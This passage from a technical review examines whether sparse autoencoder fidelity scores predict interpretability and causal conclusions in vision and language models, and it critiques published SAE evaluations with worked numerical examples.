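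From the published figures, the correlation between R² and autointerpretability over all 27 configurations is 0.22. Pooling can hide a relation, however. Here the kind of SAE accounts for 77% of the variation in autointerpretability but under 4% of the variation in R², which depends much more on the encoder. Splitting the table gives:

| Group of nine configurations | Correlation of R² with autointerpretability |
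|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.83 |
| ViT | −0.50 |
| SigLIP | −0.01 |
| Vanilla | 0.61 |
| TopK | 0.50 |
| MP | −0.18 |

With nine points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, and only DINOv2's does. That correlation mostly reflects differences between kinds of SAE, because on DINOv2 the MP SAEs have the best average on both measures and the TopK SAEs have the worst. On the ViT, the MP SAEs again have the clearest latents but have the lowest average R², and the correlation has the opposite sign.

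A practitioner would usually compare SAEs on the same encoder and dataset. There are nine such comparisons, each between three SAEs. The SAE with the highest R² also had the highest autointerpretability in four of them, compared with the three expected from guessing. The SAE with the higher R² had the higher autointerpretability in all nine comparisons of the vanilla and TopK SAEs, but in only four of the nine comparisons of the MP and TopK SAEs.

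These results are evidence against using R² to choose between SAE designs that all have a high R². They are weaker evidence about fidelity in general, because an R² of 0.89 is already high and the table includes no poor reconstructions.

Most of these SAEs are also barely sparse. The vanilla ones have 8 to 16 active latents for each dimension of the activation, and the TopK ones have 3 to 6. An SAE with that many active latents can easily get a high R².

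The vanilla SAEs may not have learned a dictionary. The highest cosine between any two of their directions is 0.2111 in all six SAEs for the ViT and SigLIP, regardless of dataset, and 0.3146 in all three for DINOv2, whose activations have half as many dimensions. Dictionaries trained on different encoders and images shouldn't agree to four decimals. Random directions would give maximum cosines of about 0.2 and 0.3 respectively, so the dictionaries probably stayed close to a shared random initialization. Almost exactly half of their latents are active, as we would expect from an encoder under almost no pressure to be sparse.

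If the vanilla SAEs' dictionaries barely changed from their random initialization, then nearly random directions reached an R² of up to 0.99 and autointerpretability scores of 0.15 to 0.35. Comparing the dictionaries before and after training would show whether this happened. The main finding doesn't depend on the vanilla SAEs, since the correlation over the other 18 configurations is 0.12.

A low score can also come from the captions. Each cell covers about 16 of DINOv2's patches, so a latent for a bird's eye gets averaged with its surroundings, and the caption may not mention the eye. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of a low score is due to the latents. The score also depends on the language model, since the same SAE scored 0.20 with the smallest Gemma model and 0.35 with a larger one. Finally, the 200 latents are the most active of 12,288, which may favour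 broad latents over specific ones.

### The monosemanticity score and its assumptions

The other interpretability score comes from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. A latent is monosemantic if it represents one concept. The score measures how similar the images are that activate it:

score = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ, summed over all pairs of different images n and m

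Here aₙ is the latent's activation on image n, rescaled from 0 to 1, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of images n and m, computed with a separate image encoder. A latent for koalas scored 0.9. CLIP's original neurons scored between 0.47 and 0.50 in the middle and late layers, which is probably close to the similarity of two random images.

The score works only if the second encoder represents images of one concept as similar. Stevens and colleagues' latent for Brazil might score poorly, although a person can name it at once, because it responds to images as different as a skyline and a flag. A latent for stripes would have the same problem with zebras and shirts. Pach and colleagues also used a smaller CLIP model to score the latents of a larger one, so the two models may have the same weaknesses.

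In their comparison of designs, Matryoshka SAEs had better interpretability scores than BatchTopK SAEs of the same size but explained 2 to 3 percentage points less of the variance. This is another case where the less faithful SAE looks more interpretable, though they compared only each SAE's best and worst latents, not typical ones.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs, while the one above divides by the sum of the weights. Suppose a latent is fully active on 2 of 10 images and inactive on the rest, and those two images have a similarity of 0.9. The weighted average is 0.9, but the printed formula gives 2 × 0.9 / 90 = 0.02. Pach and colleagues report scores up to 1.00, which the printed formula could produce only if all the images were identical and fully activated the latent, so they probably used the weighted average.

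Chiaburu and colleagues implemented the formula as printed and got scores from 0.0004 to 0.106. They read these low values as a sign that the latents are opaque, but the printed formula gives any rarely active latent a score near zero, however clear it is. In all nine combinations of encoder and dataset, the vanilla SAE scored highest, then TopK, then MP, which is also their order from most to fewest active latents. Every SAE and encoder also scored highest on CUB, presumably because all CUB images show birds. We can therefore learn little about either interpretability score from the lack of correlation between them in this study.

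### Matching latents to labelled concepts

With human labels, neither the captions nor the second encoder is needed. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses the image datasets CUB, where annotators recorded attributes such as a striped belly, and COCO, where they recorded which objects are present. For each concept, it looks for a latent that is active on the images with that label and inactive on the others. Because an SAE may split a concept across several latents, it also allows up to three latents to represent one concept, and counts the concept as present if any of them is active.

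A match could arise from things that merely occur together. One latent matched to "sports ball" was most active on four tennis scenes, one of which showed no ball. The study therefore used an image editor to make pairs that differ in a single concept, for example by giving a bird a striped belly instead of a plain one, or removing an umbrella from a street. After checking, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 COCO pairs remained. For the bird pairs, the score is

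perturbation alignment = average change in the added concept − average change in the removed concept

where the change for one pair is 1 if the matched latents switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in 100 edits the "striped" latents switch on 40 times and off 5 times, and the "plain" latents switch off 30 times and on 10 times. The score is 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55, out of a possible 2.

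The study then repeated its measurements with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Perturbation alignment dropped to nearly zero, and the matching score fell clearly. The average monosemanticity score hardly changed. CKNNA, which measures whether images keep their neighbours in the space of codes, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. An interpretability score that is nearly the same for trained and untrained SAEs is a poor standard for judging fidelity, and Chiaburu and colleagues' version of autointerpretability has not yet been tested this way.

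On the edited pairs, fidelity scores do not consistently predict whether latents will be understandable. On COCO, reconstruction error fell steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. For CLIP, perturbation alignment rose at first but then declined in three of the four kinds of SAE, while the fourth, Matryoshka, levelled off after 2,048 latents. For DINOv2, the decline was mild. Beyond a moderate dictionary size, better reconstruction tended to come with latents that responded less reliably to their matched concept.

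On CUB, fidelity and understandability sometimes moved together. Larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed held-out images worse, which the study attributes to overfitting, and with CLIP their perturbation alignment also fell. In that case, worse held-out fidelity was a useful warning of worse alignment. The labels limit what these comparisons can show, because even a clear latent can't match a label if nobody annotated what it represents.

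### Where people expect a latent to be active

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran the largest direct test with people in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, analysing about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 38 on the patch tokens of six vision transformers. Participants saw images that strongly activate a latent, with heatmaps of where it responds, and then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image.

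The resulting localizability score adjusts for how concentrated the heatmap is. A click on a spot with average heat scores 50, and a click on the hottest spot scores 100. For example, if 80% of the image is below the average heat, a click on a spot hotter than 90% of the image is halfway between the 80th and 100th percentiles, so it scores 75. On a more diffuse map, with 50% of the image below the average, the same click scores 90.

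Without this correction, tests can mislead. In an older protocol, participants choose which of two images activates a unit. When Colin and colleagues replaced the informative examples with nearly uninformative ones, participants chose correctly 60% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 54% for a ViT, compared with 50% by chance. When scores are measured from those baselines, the ViT is more interpretable than the ResNet-50, which reverses the published order.

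Localizability was highest for the supervised ViT-B (86.0), followed by the smaller ViT-S (80.3), CLIP (79.7), DINOv3 (79.6), SigLIP (71.4) and DINOv2 (71.0). Written descriptions of the latents gave a similar ranking. Neither ImageNet accuracy nor segmentation performance predicted this ranking. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's latents, which they located worst, so a researcher's feeling that they understand a latent is also weak evidence that they do.

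Localizability did correlate with how concentrated a latent's heatmaps are (0.91). This result comes from only six models, and the heatmaps also supply the correct answers, but written descriptions showed the same relation. Localized latents give people something definite to point at or name. Reconstruction error doesn't capture this because it is a sum over patches and doesn't depend on whether the patches that share a latent are adjacent or scattered across the image.

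### Concepts in pieces

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) traces this to an assumption in ordinary SAE training. Shuffling an image's patches and their codes in the same way doesn't change the training loss. The loss therefore treats each patch as independent of its neighbours, although grass or a wall usually covers many adjacent patches. A latent for grass can be inactive on some patches in the middle of a lawn, with other latents active there instead, without making the reconstruction worse.

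Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's code into a smooth part, estimated from the neighbouring patches, and a local part for what is left, such as edges and small objects. An added penalty pushes neighbouring patches to have similar smooth parts and different local parts.

They tested both designs on patch tokens from a DINOv2 model with registers, using scenes in which annotators had labelled every region. For each class, such as "sky", they found the latent whose active patches best matched the labelled region. They divided that latent's F1 score by a linear probe's and averaged the ratio over the classes that the probe could detect reliably. All figures are percentages.

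| Active latents | TopK, R² | TopK, F1 | Spatial TopK, R² | Spatial TopK, F1 | ReLU, R² | ReLU, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 45.1 | 67.0 | 40.8 | 51.5 |
| 16 | 70.4 | 57.5 | 52.4 | 65.4 | 53.7 | 50.5 |
| 64 | 83.3 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 74.4 | 44.4 |
| 256 | 91.2 | 48.0 | 69.1 | 57.3 | 85.4 | 27.8 |

This is a better test of fidelity than the 27 configurations, because the model, layer and images stay the same while R² varies widely. Within each design, F1 falls as R² rises. Among the ReLU SAEs, the one with the highest R² has the latents that fit the labelled regions worst.

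Some of the fall in F1 may come from the scoring, which counts any activation above zero as active. A dense code is likely to include many weak activations outside the right region, so choosing a threshold for each latent might reverse part of the fall.

With the same number of active latents, Spatial-SAE has a much higher F1 than the ordinary TopK SAE but a much lower R². The gap in F1 is smaller when the two have the same R². At an R² of 61.1%, the TopK SAE (8 active latents) has an F1 of 58.0% and Spatial-SAE (64 active latents) has an F1 of 61.0%. At an R² of about 70%, the two have about the same F1. Much of Spatial-SAE's advantage may therefore come from sacrificing reconstruction accuracy that doesn't help latents match the labelled regions.

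Spatial-SAE loses mostly fine detail. The ordinary SAE's R² was 11 points higher for patterns that change slowly across the image and 37 points higher for those that change from patch to patch. Labels for whole regions favour smooth latents by design, so a benchmark of eyes, beaks and edges might favour the ordinary SAE. A language model rated the latents' activation maps without being told which design produced them, and it rated Spatial-SAE higher in all four variants. However, it rated only the latents that best fit the region labels, so its ratings aren't fully independent of those labels.

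### Could fidelity still be necessary?

Fidelity could be necessary for understandable latents even if the two are only weakly correlated. For example, if latents were understandable only when R² was at least 0.5, and higher values made no further difference, SAEs with an R² between 0.89 and 0.99 would show no correlation.

A single latent probably doesn't need high fidelity to be understandable. SpLiCE's latents are readable because they are ordinary words, even though its reconstructions are poor. A linear probe for stripes can also be understandable without reconstructing anything.

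The case that fidelity matters is stronger for a dictionary as a whole than for a single latent. Suppose someone describes every latent in an SAE that misses 60% of the variance. Each description may be right, but together they leave out most of what the activations contain, and the descriptions don't reveal what is missing. Fidelity is therefore necessary for a complete account, though variance isn't the same as importance to the model.

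Mencattini and colleagues provide some evidence on how low fidelity can go before F1 suffers. When they raised the spatial penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 in one set of experiments, R² typically fell by 26 points, but F1 rose by 7. The best setting at 0.01 had an F1 of 71% with an R² of only 35%. Raising the penalty again to 0.1 lowered R² by another 28 points and F1 by 43. F1 may drop sharply once R² falls far enough below 35%, but the stronger penalty could also have caused the drop directly, by blurring distinct regions together.

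To separate these explanations, researchers would need SAEs trained on one encoder and layer, with the same number of active latents, whose reconstruction ranges from very poor to nearly perfect. They could vary reconstruction by stopping training at different points and changing the dictionary size. People would then locate or describe a random sample of latents from each SAE, with an untrained SAE as a control. If fidelity is necessary, clear latents should be absent below some level of fidelity, and both clear and obscure ones should appear above it. An average correlation would miss that pattern, so the analysis should look at the SAEs with the clearest latents at each level of fidelity. It should also repeat the comparison using FVU outside the first component and prediction agreement, because an apparent minimum R² could reflect only how much variance one dominant direction holds.

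## Do fidelity scores predict that conclusions about what the model uses will hold?

A latent can be easy to understand without affecting the model's output. For example, an SAE for CLIP might contain a clear latent for watermarks that has no effect on how CLIP classifies animals. To find out what a model uses, researchers either remove or change latents and measure the effect on the output, or compare the latents of two models. The conclusions they usually draw each require something different of the decomposition.

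| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| This latent matters to the prediction | Removing the latent takes away something the original model contains and doesn't create a new error |
| Suppressing these latents removes a bias | The latents carry the misleading cue and little else, and the part of the activation that the SAE misses doesn't carry it too |
| Model A represents things differently from model B | The SAEs fit both models equally well, or the models differ by more than unequal fit could explain |

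A fidelity score measures the reconstruction with every latent in place, but conclusions about what the model uses depend on what happens when some latents change or on how one SAE compares with another.

### The most important latents in GPT-2 rarely recur

Delisle and Tan tested how far importance rankings can be trusted in language models. They set one latent at a time to zero in the reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and recorded how much the loss rose compared with the full reconstruction. They then looked for the same latents in SAEs trained from other random initializations. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some direction in that SAE.

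Of the 50 most important latents in GPT-2, 47 had no match in another SAE, although the SAEs explained 99.6% of the variance. Among 50 latents chosen at random, only about 27 would have had no match. The most important latents therefore recurred less often than random ones, whereas we would expect them to recur more often if the model relied on them.

The failure is concentrated at the very top of the ranking. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 latents recurred, compared with 46% of the top 150 and 60% of the top 300. Across all latents, importance and recurrence had a weak positive correlation. But researchers usually study the top of the ranking, for example when they trace which latents produce a prediction.

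The same reversal appeared in every language model whose first principal component holds at least 93% of the variance. It didn't appear in the two Gemma models, where that component holds 78% and 70% of the variance and about nine in ten of the top 50 latents recurred.

### How latents that cancel come to look important

Suppose an activation is (12, 0, 0), where the first number is the dominant component. An SAE could reconstruct it with one latent that points along (1, 0, 0). It could also use two latents with the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with an activation of 10:

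10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 10 × (0.6, −0.8, 0) = (12, 0, 0)

The second numbers, 8 and −8, cancel. If a researcher removes the first latent, the reconstruction becomes (6, −8, 0). This halves the dominant component and introduces a large negative second number that was not in the original activation. The loss may rise sharply, so the latent looks important even though the model never used anything that the latent represents on its own.

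An SAE trained from another random start might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. Its reconstruction is just as exact, but the cosine between either of its directions and either of the earlier ones is only 0.36, so the latents don't match. Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles. Each language model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the dictionary, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred.

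To test whether cancellation causes the damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent that lies outside the dominant component. In GPT-2 this produced 97.5% of the total damage. That result isn't decisive, because ordinary latents also lie almost entirely outside the component, and the Gemma models gave similar figures. A more direct measure takes the latents' contributions outside the component and divides the sum of their squared lengths by the squared length of their sum. A ratio near 1 means little cancels. The ratio ranged from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B for latents aligned with the dominant component, and from 0.89 to 0.99 for random sets of latents.

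SAEs with nearly identical fidelity scores can differ greatly in whether their most important latents recur. In the example, the cancelling pair needs a total activation of 20 and the single aligned latent needs 12. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active latents, so its training does not favor the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on total activation to the training loss of their GPT-2 SAEs, recurrence among the top 50 latents rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active latents, the FVU and the FVU outside the first component all changed by less than 1%.

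A researcher can exclude latents that are partly aligned with the dominant component from the ranking without retraining the SAE. In GPT-2, this raised recurrence among the top 50 latents to 77.5%. Removing one of the new top 50 caused an average of 0.013 nats of damage, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50, so the excluded latents had accounted for most of the apparent importance.

The corrected ranking also did better in an editing test on three of four models. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from the top 50 and edited them to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. The edit also had to leave the preference alone when only another noun changed. With the corrected ranking, the success rate rose from 0% to 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-2B it was about 64% with either ranking. Recurrence is therefore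 a useful check, but it doesn't guarantee that the latents control the behaviour.

A latent's importance also depends on how the researcher removes it. Delisle and Tan replaced each active value with another of that latent's active values. In GPT-2, 83% of the resulting top 50 recurred even without correction, compared with only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

### What the vision experiment tested

Delisle and Tan's test on images was much narrower. They compared SAEs trained on DINOv2-base from three random starts, and 28.8% of all active latents recurred. Bypassing the dominant component, which made the top latents in language models far more reproducible, lowered this rate to 16.6%.

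They don't report an importance ranking for these latents or the effect of removing any of them. Only studies of language models have found evidence that the most important latents recur least, that they cancel, and that a correction fixes the ranking.

The same thing could well happen in DINOv2, because its first component holds 96% of the variance and the SAEs limit only the number of active latents. Testing this would require a task. A researcher could rank latents by how much removing each one changes a frozen probe's class probabilities, then retrain the SAE and check whether the top 50 latents reappear.

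One possible explanation for the drop from 28.8% to 16.6% is that latents pointing mostly along a dominant component match each other easily, whatever else they represent. Some of the matches behind the 28.8% would then have little to do with image content. Consistent with this, recurrence was also low, at 14% to 16%, in the versions of DINOv2 with registers whose first component holds only 4% of the variance. All of these rates may also be low because the SAEs were trained on only 512 images, or about 131,000 patches, while the language SAEs were trained on 5 million tokens.

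### SAEs with frozen random parts

If an SAE's scores are evidence that it has learned what the model uses, an SAE that was barely allowed to learn should score much worse. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, by restricting SAEs in three ways:

- A frozen decoder keeps every dictionary direction at its random starting value, while the encoder learns.
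- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
- A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate each latent, while the activation thresholds and the dictionary learn.

The results are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents, averaged over three random starts. Probing measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept. Causal editing is the RAVEL test, in which an edit should change one fact without changing others.

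| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also had an autointerpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful latents.

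Variance explained best distinguished trained SAEs from restricted ones. The trained SAE scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons across layers and models, compared with 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. But variance explained didn't predict how well edits work. The soft-frozen SAE lost seven points of variance explained but nothing on editing, and the frozen decoder explained more variance than the frozen encoder but did worse on editing.

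The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length 0.6, or 36% of its squared length. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a learned part of 0.6 is large enough to make a latent represent something specific, even if the direction stays close to its start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start almost never lies within reach of any given true direction, but a latent doesn't have to match that direction exactly to be useful for editing.

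The scores fall only gradually as the decoder is given less freedom to learn. At a minimum cosine of 0.95, the learned part can be at most 10% of the squared length, and the causal editing score was 0.681. With the decoder fully frozen, it fell to 0.554, clearly below the trained SAE's score. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that good scores don't require accurate directions, but weaker evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

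Korznikov and colleagues answer a likely objection, that SAEs represent concepts with groups of latents and so shouldn't be judged one latent at a time. When they gave the probe five latents instead of one, the trained SAEs outperformed the best restricted ones by only 3% to 8%. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a rejection of SAEs.

For image models, they made only a visual comparison. They looked at the images that activate latents in published SAEs for four layers of CLIP ViT-B/32 and in SAEs with entirely random weights. Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The best quantitative evidence for images is the concept-annotation study described earlier, in which an untrained SAE's latents hardly responded to edits of single concepts. However, an untrained SAE is easier to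 outperform than a soft-frozen one, so comparing trained and soft-frozen SAEs on image models would still be informative.

### What to do with the part the SAE misses

An activation equals its reconstruction plus an error. A researcher who edits a latent has to decide whether to pass that error to the model too.

In the example from the first section, an SAE reconstructs (3, 4.5) as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which leaves an error of (0, 0.5). If a researcher sets the latent to zero and drops the error, the model receives (0, 0), and its output changes because of both the edit and the missing error. Comparing this output with the output for the unedited reconstruction (3, 4), as Delisle and Tan did, helps separate the two effects. However, the later layers still respond to a distorted activation, and may react to the edit differently than they normally would.

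The alternative is to add only the change caused by the edit to the original activation:

edited activation = x + D(z′ − z)

Here z is the original code and z′ is the edited code. The model receives (0, 0.5), and any change in the output must come from the edit, even if the reconstruction is poor.

But the error can contain some of what the researcher wants to remove. If the second number represents orange fur, 0.5 of the original 4.5 remains after the edit. So even if suppressing a latent has no effect, the model may still be using the part of the concept that remains in the error. A better reconstruction limits how much of the concept can remain there, but total variance explained doesn't show whether this particular concept is in the error.

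### Suppressing latents in CLIP

In the steering paper, Joseph and colleagues tried to make CLIP ignore misleading cues. One task was to classify celebrities in CelebA photographs as male or female, with blond hair as the misleading cue. Another was to separate waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. For each layer, they selected latents whose average activation on images with the cue exceeded their average on images without it by more than a threshold. They set them to zero and tested CLIP again.

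They chose the threshold on separate validation images in two ways. The strict version had to improve both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination of class and cue that CLIP classifies least accurately. The relaxed version could lose up to 4% accuracy on other groups.

| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 77.8% | 22.4% |
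| Best result, strict threshold | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Best result, relaxed threshold | 86.7% | 36.6% |
| Random latents, strict threshold | 77.8% | 22.3–22.4% |
| CLIP's own neurons, strict threshold | 77.2–78.9% | 22.4% |

The controls support the claim that the selected latents carry the cue. Random latents hardly changed worst-group accuracy, and neither did individual neurons that Joseph and colleagues chose by the same rule. With the relaxed threshold, neurons reached 80.6% on CelebA, still well below the best SAE.

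However, the strict gains are small. All the CelebA scores are multiples of 1/180, so the worst group probably has 180 images, and the rise from 77.8% to 81.1% would be a net gain of six correctly classified images. It is also the best result from 12 layers and five kinds of SAE, and selecting the best result tends to exaggerate the effect. On Waterbirds, even 36.6% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Suppression weakened CLIP's reliance on the background but was far from removing it.

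The main results table makes the Waterbirds result look better than it was. It lists the worst-group accuracy of 24.6% next to an overall accuracy of 72.0%, up from 68.8%. According to the appendix, these figures come from different SAEs. The SAE that reached 24.6% on the worst group had an overall accuracy of 69.0%, and the one that reached 72.0% overall lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.7%.

In these results, fidelity doesn't predict at which layer suppression works best. Across the paper's TopK SAEs for layers 1 to 11, the correlation between variance explained and the strict gain on CelebA is 0.09. The layer 9 SAE explains 83% of the variance and its gain was one image, while the layer 2 SAE explains 68% and its gain was three. The comparison is rough because the layers differ in many ways and the gains are only a few images each.

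Low fidelity may have mattered so little because Joseph and colleagues probably added the reconstruction error back. They write each activation as a reconstruction plus an error, and suppressing random latents left accuracy exactly unchanged in most layers. That result would be surprising if they had replaced the activations with reconstructions that miss up to 32% of the variance.

The third task was to resist typographic attacks, in which writing a word such as "tiger" on an image misleads CLIP. Joseph and colleagues compared ordinary images with copies that had text added, and suppressed 495 of the 49,152 latents in the last layer. Accuracy rose on all three sets of attacked images, from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67%, and 54% to 79%, and fell by 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet images. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that adds a learned token before the class name, reached 73%, 66% and 83%.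 The 25-point gain on the last set is the strongest result in the paper. The published tables of random-latent controls cover only CelebA and Waterbirds, so the evidence that these particular latents matter is less complete for this task.

### Turning an edit back into an image

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie et al., 2026) edits latents to find out what they represent. Two latents that represent different things, for example the presence of a pattern and its density, can activate on the same patches, so they can't be distinguished by looking at the images that activate them most. The paper therefore increases or reduces a latent and uses a separately trained decoder to turn the edited patch tokens into an image. In one case, increasing a latent associated with pale tail feathers turned the tail bright white, which ruled out the possibility that the latent represented the bird's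 pose.

They add only the change in the edited latent to the original activation, because the SAE's reconstruction errors would otherwise alter the image too. They also edit only the patches that account for 80% of the latent's activation.

To test whether the edited images help, they gave a language model evidence about a latent and had it guess which of two similar images activates the latent more. The test covered 1,000 latents with five pairs each, and chance accuracy is 50%. On bird photographs with DINOv3, accuracy was 73.0% when the model saw only images with high and low activation, and 74.8% when it also saw edited images. Adding edited images raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and model, and lowered it by 0.7 points in the eighth, ImageNet with DINOv3.

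These tests show what a latent represents, but not whether DINOv3 relies on it for a prediction. A second experiment comes closer to testing this by tracing how patch-token latents contribute to a CLS-token latent. Gu and colleagues used gradients to find the patch latents with the most influence on a CLS latent, combined their directions, and moved the patches along the combined direction. As a control, they moved the same patches along the plain gradient by the same total amount.

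The plain gradient stopped working once the change exceeded about 1% of the length of the patch activations, because the images collapsed. The combined latents kept increasing the target for changes up to about 20% of that length. With more than 32 patch latents, they also changed the target more selectively. The control makes it unlikely that just any direction that influences the target would work as well.

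However, the edits often failed. CLS latents changed in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases, and single patch latents in only 64.4%. Gu and colleagues attribute the failures to limits of the SAEs and the image decoder. Adding the reconstruction error back prevents it from affecting an edit, but can't correct a latent whose direction is wrong.

### Comparing models whose SAEs fit unequally

Researchers who compare two models using SAEs usually train a separate SAE for each, so a difference in the latents can come from the models or from how well each SAE fit. Zhang (2026) faces this problem in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, which examines whether pruning makes vision transformers easier to interpret.

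Pruning sets a large share of a model's weights to zero, and further training (finetuning) then recovers most of the lost accuracy. Since finetuning changes a model even without pruning, Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same finetuning. Comparing the original with this copy shows the effect of finetuning, and comparing the copy with the pruned model shows the effect of pruning.

Zhang trained one SAE on the last layer's CLS token for each model and took the 50 latents most active on each class. Discriminability measures how well a latent separates its class from other images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For DeiT-III, a supervised vision transformer, it was 0.687 in the original model, 0.673 in the finetuned copy, and 0.661 in the model with 70% of its weights removed. About half of the total drop of 0.026 appeared with finetuning alone, but without the finetuned copy, all of it would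 have looked like an effect of pruning. In DeiT-B, a related model, finetuning raised discriminability.

Comparing the pruned model with the finetuned copy can't separate differences between the models from differences between their SAEs, because each model has its own SAE. A difference of 0.012 could mean that pruning mixed the classes together, or that one SAE fitted slightly worse or had a worse random initialization. Zhang's confidence intervals come from resampling classes, so they don't capture variation between SAE training runs.

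Zhang deals with unequal fit directly in another part of the study, on class circuits. A class circuit is a small set of the model's internal units that still reproduces its decisions about one class when average values replace all the others. A circuit can be smaller simply because it is less faithful, so Zhang trimmed the circuits of all the models to the same fidelity before comparing their sizes. The measure was Cohen's kappa:

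κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa matters when a model rarely predicts the class. If the model predicts it on 10% of images, a circuit that always outputs "no" agrees with the model 90% of the time. Chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0.

At equal kappa, the circuits of pruned models were slightly larger than the original's, at 15.6% to 15.9% of all units compared with 15.0%. When Zhang matched plain agreement instead, the circuits of the models with 90% of their weights removed were 0.5 to 1.0 points smaller than the original's, though these differences were within the margin of error. Changing the fidelity measure therefore reversed the apparent direction of the result.

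These circuits also passed a test that doesn't depend on their fidelity scores. Zhang removed 70% of the original model's weights without finetuning, then restored some of them. Restoring the weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, compared with at most 42% when the same number of weights were restored in other classes' circuits or among random units. The circuits agreed with the model on only about 90% of images, so an imperfect copy can still be used to identify what a model depends on.

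An SAE comparison could use the same approach. Researchers would train several SAEs per model, match them on the number of active latents and on prediction agreement, and check whether results differ more between models than between SAEs of the same model. Matching on variance explained would be risky, because models can differ greatly in how much variance their first component holds. If one model is a finetuned copy of the other, researchers could also apply each SAE to both models. A difference in discriminability that appears with both SAEs is more likely to come from the models.
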